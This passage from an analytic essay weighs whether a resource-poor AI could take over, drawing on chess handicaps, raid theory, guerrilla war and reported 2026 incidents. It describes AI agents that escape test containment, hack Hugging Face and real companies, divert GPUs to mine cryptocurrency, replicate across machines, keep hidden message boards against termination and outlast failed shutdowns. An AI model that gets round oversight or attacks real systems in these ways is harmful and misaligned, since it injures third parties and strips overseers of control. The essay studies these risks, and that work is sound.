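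By analogy, an AI with few resources would want a fast and confusing conflict, and people would do better to slow it down and make it simple. Isolating networks or halting automated trading would be like exchanging pieces in chess. Both sides would lose something, but the AI might lose the means of doing anything complicated. However, people in a real conflict aren't guaranteed time to respond. Leela has to wait for its opponent to move, whereas a fast AI could take a thousand actions before a committee could meet.

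### Friction, growth and second chances

Chess has almost no friction. Pieces always go where the player sends them, and they never run out of fuel or change sides. The few accidents in Leela's record came from outside the game. Leela lost one game because a Windows update restarted the computer, and Kaufman left that game out of a count of its losses. In Jerusalem, a crash turned a promising position into a draw. An AI in a real conflict would also suffer such accidents, and they would affect the outcome. Leela's results therefore show that skill can make up for missing resources against a fallible opponent, but they provide little evidence about how well skill can overcome friction.

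Both players can also see the whole board and know all the rules. The real world has secrets, alliances, betrayals and new technology, and titotal accepts that these would favour the more intelligent side. Skill matters little in games with few possible moves, such as noughts and crosses, where two sensible players always draw even if one is much cleverer. If the value of skill keeps rising with the number of possible actions, it should be enormous in politics or war, but more possibilities can also add uncertainty that nobody can reduce. A genius and an ordinary forecaster would both do badly at predicting the weather on a given day next year. Skill probably matters most in tasks with many options and quick feedback, such as breaking into computers, and less in long plans that depend on other people's choices.

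For the bootstrapping objection, the most serious limitation of the chess evidence is that players cannot gain new pieces except by promoting a pawn. Critics of the 2023 experiment pointed out that an AI in Leela's position could refuse to play until it had gathered more resources or found an ally. But the handicap in a real conflict could be far greater than a queen.

Losing a game also does Leela no harm, and its bots had played more than a million games by December 2025. Suppose that an AI attempting a takeover had to get through five crises in a row, each with the risk of defeat that Leela faced at Jerusalem, 5 in 31. Even if a draw were enough to survive, the AI would get through all five only about 42% of the time.

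Stockfish was already superhuman in 2023, and so was Leela before its special training, yet both played poorly when giving a handicap. Leela became good at it through repeated games against an imitation of human play. An AI might know a great deal about human error from what people have written, but it could not practice a takeover thousands of times in the real world. People, however, can experiment on an AI they control. One strong amateur found by trial and error that sharp openings worked better against Leela than quiet ones, and eventually beat it at knight odds.

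### A few minutes of superiority

Unlike a chess player, who has to face all the opponent's pieces on one board, a military commander can sometimes choose to fight where the enemy has few soldiers or isn't ready. William McRaven, the US Navy SEAL officer who later commanded the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, built a theory on this possibility. His book *Spec Ops* studies eight operations between 1940 and 1976 to explain how small forces beat larger or well-defended ones.

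McRaven's answer is relative superiority, a condition in which an attacking force, generally the smaller one, has a decisive advantage over its opponent. The attackers need it only at the target and only until they have finished. In May 1940, 69 German soldiers landed by glider on the Belgian fort of Eben Emael, which had a garrison of 650. They disabled the guns with shaped charges, which concentrate explosive force in one direction. McRaven judges that the Germans achieved relative superiority within five minutes, although the Belgians fought on for another day.

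McRaven calls the time before that point the area of vulnerability. In the 1943 rescue of Benito Mussolini from a mountain hotel, it was only 12% of the mission, according to Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025). Nine men from the gliders gained the advantage over 250 guards within four minutes of landing. If attackers face a 5% chance of a fatal setback in each exposed minute, they survive four minutes 81% of the time and forty minutes only 13% of the time. A quick attack therefore shortens the time attackers spend with a thin safety margin but doesn't widen the margin.

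McRaven lists six principles that make this possible: simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. Simplicity reduces the number of steps that can fail, and repetition, meaning rehearsal, makes each step more reliable. He expects the principles to keep friction manageable, not to remove it, and a raid can still fail for reasons no rehearsal would reveal. In 1970 American troops spent 26 minutes at the Son Tay camp in North Vietnam and carried out their plan almost perfectly, but the North Vietnamese had already moved the prisoners the troops came to rescue.

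The eight raids McRaven studied are the best military support for the idea that precision can replace slack, but he writes that all of them had "virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence" behind them. Governments supplied the aircraft, training and information, and a failed raid would not have ended the war for either side. In terms of the bootstrapping objection, the raids had thin safety margins, but the governments that launched them had wide ones. An escaped AI might plan as well as a national staff, but it would have to find its own equipment and might not survive a single failure.

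Local superiority also has to last long enough to achieve the aim. Mussolini's rescuers still had to get him off the mountain, and regular troops reinforced them. At Saint-Nazaire in 1942 the British rammed an old destroyer full of explosives into a German-held dock and put it out of use for the rest of the war, but of about 610 men who took part, 169 died and some 215 became prisoners. A review in Small Wars Journal notes that McRaven himself considered special operations a poor way to hold ground. It also finds that his principles leave too little room for luck and the enemy's mistakes. In *Special Operations and Strategy*, James Kiras objects that studies of great raids do little to explain how such operations combine with other military and political action to produce lasting effects.

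An AI could use a raid to steal money, copy its weights or disable a rival. Each of these takes minutes, and the gains may last. But an AI that takes over has to keep control, so a takeover resembles the long occupations that McRaven's theory does not cover.

### Ten against one

Mao Zedong had a method for turning local victories into a lasting shift in the balance of strength. In *Problems of Strategy in China's Revolutionary War* (1936), he advised the Red Army to "pit one against ten" in the war as a whole and ten against one in each battle. *On Protracted War* (1938) applied the idea to the war with Japan. Mao expected China to retreat at first, wear down the invaders through a long stalemate, and finally counterattack. Until then, he wanted Chinese forces to surround isolated enemy units with much larger numbers and destroy them quickly.

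The square law, if it held, would put a price on this method. Suppose that a force A meets an equally skilled enemy B in N separate groups of equal size, with no reinforcements on either side. Each battle reduces A² by (B/N)², so all N battles reduce it by B²/N. The smaller force wins if:

N > (B/A)²

An army outnumbered ten to one has to divide its enemy into more than a hundred groups, each no more than a tenth of the army's initial size. Mao's slogan happens to match this arithmetic. But the army also has to win a hundred battles in a row, and with a 99% chance of winning each, it would succeed only 37% of the time.

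The Communists' own campaigns show both the value and the limits of concentration. In the winter of 1930–31, about 40,000 of their soldiers faced 100,000 Nationalists in Jiangxi. They let the enemy advance, then attacked one exposed force of some 9,000 men and captured nearly all of it and its commander. The other columns soon withdrew. By 1934 the Nationalists had learned to advance slowly behind lines of blockhouses, and the Communist leadership tried to defend fixed positions. Around 86,000 people fled on the Long March that October, and fewer than 10,000 reached the northwest with Mao a year later.

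Mao blamed the defeat mainly on the leadership for abandoning his method. He was partly right, but the blockhouses had also made isolated enemy units much harder to find. A stronger side that stays together and accepts slow progress can deny the weaker side the isolated targets it depends on.

Mao's strategy also had more slack than his slogan suggests. His armies could retreat into China's enormous territory and replace their losses from its large population. He told commanders to equip their troops with captured weapons and, in the later civil war, to fill their ranks with captured soldiers. Local victories then supplied the means for larger ones, much as Kokotajlo describes for the conquistadors. For an AI, territory might correspond to many hidden copies and captured weapons to stolen computers. If its victories bring in nothing it can use, the AI can win battles by concentrating its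 forces but will remain as weak as before.

### How often weaker sides win

In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), the political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft examined about 200 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as strong as the other. The stronger side won about 71% of them, but its win rate fell over time.

| Period | Wars won by the weaker side |
|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 12% |
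| 1850–99 | 21% |
| 1900–49 | 35% |
| 1950–98 | 55% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the results to how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct approach attacks or defends against the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, targets the enemy's will to fight. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when their approaches differed. Guerrillas who avoid battle can prolong a war until a conventional army gives up, but they usually lose if they face that army in the open. This would explain why weaker sides have won more often as they have increasingly used guerrilla methods against conventional attacks.

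His measure of strength exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. It multiplies population by the size of the armed forces, so a country with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its opponent counts as ten times as strong. It also includes troops the stronger side never sent to the war. Jeffrey Record's *Beating Goliath* (2007) gives more weight to foreign help, which many successful weaker sides received. North Vietnam, for example, fought the United States with Soviet and Chinese weapons.

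Strength may also partly determine the choice of strategy. A group with some popular support and safe places to hide can wage a guerrilla war, whereas one without them may have to fight in the open and lose. The sample also omits the many weak groups that surrender or never rebel. Strong states likewise avoid some wars they expect to lose, which pushes the figures the other way.

Another explanation, which Andrew Mack proposed in 1975, is that large states lose small wars because their own survival isn't at stake, so their citizens eventually tire of the war. Arreguín-Toft replied that the stronger side has less at stake in most such wars, including the many it wins, so this difference cannot by itself explain why it loses some and wins others.

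Even so, the comparison with AI depends on what each side stands to lose. The weaker side in these wars often won by outlasting an invader that could go home. The Vietnamese Communists did not have to conquer the United States, and the Americans still had their own country after they withdrew. A misaligned AI that wanted only to be left alone might succeed similarly, by making itself too troublesome to remove. But if it sought to rule, the people fighting it would have nowhere to withdraw to and, once they understood its aim, strong reason to keep fighting.

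## What AI agents with few resources have managed so far

AI agents offer more direct evidence on the practical objection than wars or chess games do. An agent is an AI model that can take actions such as running programs, sending email or spending money. Researchers have tested whether agents can obtain computers and copy themselves, and a few businesses have put agents in charge of shops. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that agents had acted against real organisations during tests. None attempted a takeover, but they had to solve some of the problems that a fugitive AI would face.

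### Computing power

An escaped AI needs chips to run on. RepliBench, a set of tests from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The stages include obtaining computing power and money, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to them. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled with the later stages. The tests used simplified, controlled environments, and AISI warns that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself or would try to.

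Being good at the early stages helps a model only a little if it usually fails at the later ones. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of obtaining money, a 90% chance of obtaining computers, and a 30% chance at each of the two later stages. It would complete all four about 7% of the time. Perfect skill at the early stages would raise this to only 9%, whereas doubling its chance at each later stage would raise it to 29%.

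At least one agent has diverted computing power without permission. Wang and colleagues report in *Let It Flow* that ROME, an agent running on Alibaba's cloud, used GPUs meant for other work to mine cryptocurrency. The GPUs belonged to somebody else, who could take them back. Some researchers class such behaviour as specification gaming, in which a system finds an unintended shortcut to a reward, rather than evidence of a deeper goal.

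### Money

Andon Labs, a small company that tests AI agents in real businesses, installed an AI-run vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the trial led to AI-run shops and cafés within a year. Andon and Anthropic also put a machine in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, where people quickly manipulated the agent, according to *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (Retail Customer Experience, 2026). The agent's backers lost a little merchandise as a result, but an AI living on its own earnings would have to cover such losses itself.

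In 2026 Andon signed a three-year lease on a San Francisco shop and put Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's models, in charge. Luna had a company card, a phone, email, internet access and security cameras, and was told to make a profit. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with empty front windows, no signs, no price tags and far too many candles. Early reports put its revenue at only $2,000. Axel Backlund, one of Andon's founders, said that Luna could do each necessary task individually but might lack something more strategic that a profitable shop needs.

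If a data-centre GPU costs $2 an hour to rent, $2,000 pays for one for about six weeks, with nothing spent on premises, wages or goods. The same amount would run Sable's hidden base of 2,000 GPUs for half an hour.

Andon's café in Stockholm had similar trouble. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how its agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. When tomatoes spoiled, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its odder purchases. These mistakes did little harm because the café had staff who noticed them and an owner who could pay for them.

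Shopkeeping is probably a poor guide to what an AI could earn, since agents are much better at software than at judging what a kitchen needs, and freelance programming doesn't require a lease. But even a strong agent can find it hard to start from nothing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which the model Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. The number would have cost a few dollars at most, but the model tried several ways of getting the money and all of them failed. It got an account only because it found an email service that didn't require a number.

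### Copies

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested whether an agent could break into another computer on a test network and start a working copy of a model there. The team included members of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts and GPT-5 in none. Among newer models, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 81%. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single data-centre GPU, also succeeded in 33%. A successful copy could then attack another machine and copy itself there.

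Only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Decoder explains that Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so the researchers had them install a Qwen model instead, which makes their figures less direct evidence of self-replication. The new copy received the agent's instructions but would not have inherited any goals that Claude or GPT had acquired in training.

Palisade also built a simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of equally vulnerable targets. In it, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, equivalent to doubling every 53 minutes. Growth at that rate depends on nobody removing the copies. If each copy instead makes a fixed number of attempts before someone finds and deletes it, each must leave more than one successor on average for their number to keep growing.

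| Success rate per attempt | Attempts before deletion | Average successors per copy | Chance that a line starting from one copy dies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1 | 0.33 | 100% |
| 33% | 4 | 1.32 | 45% |
| 81% | 1 | 0.81 | 100% |
| 81% | 2 | 1.62 | 6% |

Even an agent with Opus 4.6's success rate dies out if defenders delete each copy after one attempt. In the second row, an example of a thin-margin stage, a line that starts from one copy has a 45% chance of dying out, but the lines from ten copies with independent risks have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of all dying out. The AI therefore needs a little luck at the start and very little afterwards, unless defenders find a way to delete many copies together.

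Success rates would be lower on real networks. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environments to "soft jelly" and expects far less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Suitable machines are also scarce. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 gigabytes of memory, more than an ordinary graphics card has. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert who considers the threat probably less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords.

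Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director and one of the paper's contributors, thinks that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI, because it could spread to thousands of computers. The jump from 6% to 81% between two versions of Opus supports the concern about speed. But the test ended once a copy was running, so it is little evidence of whether the copy would last a month, the stage where AISI found models weakest.

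### Agents outside their test environments

The longest of the 2026 incidents began at OpenAI, which was training several research models it didn't plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving notes for one another in a shared internal service on 12 May. Some also found ways to access the internet.

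In July OpenAI tested these agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. The set included 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Unable to solve the exercises, the agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, ran programs on dozens of its servers and copied some private data. They also gained full control of a research cluster inside OpenAI.

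Most of the agents already had the right answers by then. Some had read that the test also checked how a model found its answer, and they spent days trying to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the later attacks gained them nothing. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

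OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, and later a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. In all four, Claude was looking for a "flag", a piece of secret information hidden on a fictional target's computer. Claude's instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. AISI had its own incident on 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking exercise, and its *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

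| Agents | Aim | What they gained | How long it lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research models, May–July | Answers to test exercises | Hugging Face servers and some data, and an OpenAI cluster | 68 days from the first note to the alert | OpenAI stopped the tests |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | A flag | Access to outside systems | 10–34 hours | Anthropic found it in August |
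| Claude Opus 4.7 | A flag | Credentials and several hundred database rows | 10–34 hours per run | Anthropic found it in July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A flag | Code running on 15 outside systems, and a security company's database | 10–34 hours, with the malicious software online for one | The host removed the software automatically |
| Anthropic research model | A flag | One company's application | 10–34 hours | The model stopped when it realised the target was real |
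| Several models at AISI, July | A flag | Unauthorised contact with real systems | Contained about an hour after discovery | AISI intervened |
| OpenAI research model, 20 September | Results for a search task | A public chatbot | Nearly three hours | OpenAI stopped the run |

In July, Anthropic thought that Claude had mostly believed it was in a simulation during the incidents, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. In a later, longer assessment, Anthropic still found no wider goals, no coordination and no attempt to hide, but concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers reran part of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model stopped partly by luck, since it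 continued in most reruns.

Before it attacked anyone, the early version of Opus 4.6 had repeatedly tried to abandon its task, but the test gave it no way to. An AI that aimed to gather resources would presumably not have asked to leave.

The behaviour also varied with the model and the setting. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI attributes two unauthorised actions in AISI's runs to GPT-5.6 Sol, and notes that nobody had told the agents explicitly what they could and couldn't do online.

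### The pause of September 2026

OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks in August. According to Fortune (2026), its new rules required monitoring tools to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting dangerous activity. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false, they had to pause the run. In the worst case, an agent would have about an hour to act after the tools detected the activity.

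On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in its restrictions and reached a public chatbot while doing a search task that should have used an offline copy of the web, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that monitoring flagged the breach after 15 minutes, but the model kept running for another two and a half hours. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) also reports.

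The agent gained very little, and OpenAI's accounts describe no attempt at anything beyond the search task. OpenAI still stopped the run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI had first tightened its security controls and barred internet access for frontier training.

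One agent's minor success led OpenAI to pause its work with every comparable model, although the agent was only looking something up. If several of those models had been secretly working towards a takeover, they would all have lost their computers.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around websites' restrictions, both in tests and in internal use. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) covers the same October disclosure. Anthropic soon responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

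### Recovering when a plan fails

Some people in the alignment debate expect the first dangerous agents to be unusually bad at recovering from setbacks. An agent may become excellent at breaking into computers, which could be enough to make it dangerous, while it is still poor at planning months ahead. Such agents would plan less because planning is difficult for them or takes a lot of resources. If so, the practical objection is strongest against these agents.

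The opposing argument is that an AI needn't plan as people do. Human organisations need a simple plan that everyone can remember, such as an invasion of northern France, and changing it takes a lot of effort. An AI has far more working memory and could pursue a thousand small plans at once, dropping those that fail. Chess programs already change direction in ways that look strange to human players. On this view, an AI would rarely need to rescue any particular plan.

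The 2026 incidents provide some support for the second argument. On 4 July the OpenAI agents lost their message board after their heavy traffic crashed the service hosting it. OpenAI removed credentials, rebuilt the service and wiped the notes. By 8 July, when the rebuild finished, agents had set up a new board and regained internet access. Other agents had been keeping notes on a public German wiki. When its administrator began deleting the pages, one agent made a backup page that it expected to last longer, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. Researchers who studied the wiki found posts about preserving information in case individual agents were terminated.

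The notes gave the agents a form of redundancy that required few resources. An agent disappears when its run ends, but its successors can continue from what it wrote down, which makes long plans easier for short-lived agents. An assessment of how well one agent recovers may therefore underestimate what a group can do as its members change.

But the same agents were bad at noticing when a whole effort no longer made sense. They spent days attacking Hugging Face to satisfy a check that didn't exist. Their traffic had destroyed their first message board, and later one group's messages blocked another's while the group sending them ignored requests to pause. One agent hesitated to attack a real company, then went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating this as permission from someone in charge. Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive steps to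 stop the transfer of private data. Anyone commanding these agents would have had to worry about both their obedience and their judgement.

Mona's tomatoes and Claude's phone number fit the same pattern. Agents recover fairly well when an obstacle is specific and they find out quickly whether their next attempt works. They do worse when they have to question the plan or predict how people will react. The backup page on the wiki is a partial exception because it took some foresight, but the pattern explains why agents look resilient inside computer systems and incompetent in a café.

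Persistence can even be a disadvantage. If each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting someone who ends the effort, an agent that keeps trying succeeds two times in three. But if the task has no solution, it is certain to get caught eventually. Many of OpenAI's agents were in a similar position with the 198 unsolved exercises, and few gave up. A covert AI would need to recognise unsolvable tasks early.

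### Who paid for the failures

The agents in these incidents had few resources of their own, but hardly any had thin margins in the sense relevant to the objection. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied the chips and electricity, and started new runs whether or not earlier ones had failed. The Hugging Face attack was possible partly because OpenAI restarted its tests after the July outage. At AISI, about 8% of runs led to unauthorised action, so at least one of the 122 runs was almost certain to. At that rate, a fugitive AI that could make only one attempt would have about an 8% chance.

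Hugging Face and OpenAI were also able to respond, and the agents kept very little of what they had gained access to. OpenAI's account describes no agent copying its own weights to an outside computer, and Anthropic found that Claude had not done so in the incidents it reported in July. The incidents therefore fit better with the view that people give an AI its safety margin than with the view that an escaped AI can build its own.

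These incidents are weak evidence about what an AI could keep if it tried. The agents wanted test answers, so they had no reason to hold on to a server afterwards. Developers had switched off many of their usual safeguards, which makes the incidents look more alarming than everyday use would be. On the other hand, the main OpenAI model was never available to the public, and AISI's published RepliBench results come from models that are more than a year old. Outsiders' tests tend to lag behind what the leading companies have internally.

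Companies are now using the same kind of agent to look for weaknesses in their own defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. The company can repair those gaps before restarting work, but the findings also confirm that the earlier defences would not have held against these models.

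Detection outside the laboratories was much worse. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's July report, the two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Nobody discovered the January incident for about seven months, not even Anthropic, which had the full transcript. By then the run was over, and no agent remained to use the access. An AI that was still running somewhere and wanted to stay there could have had those seven months to widen its safety margin.
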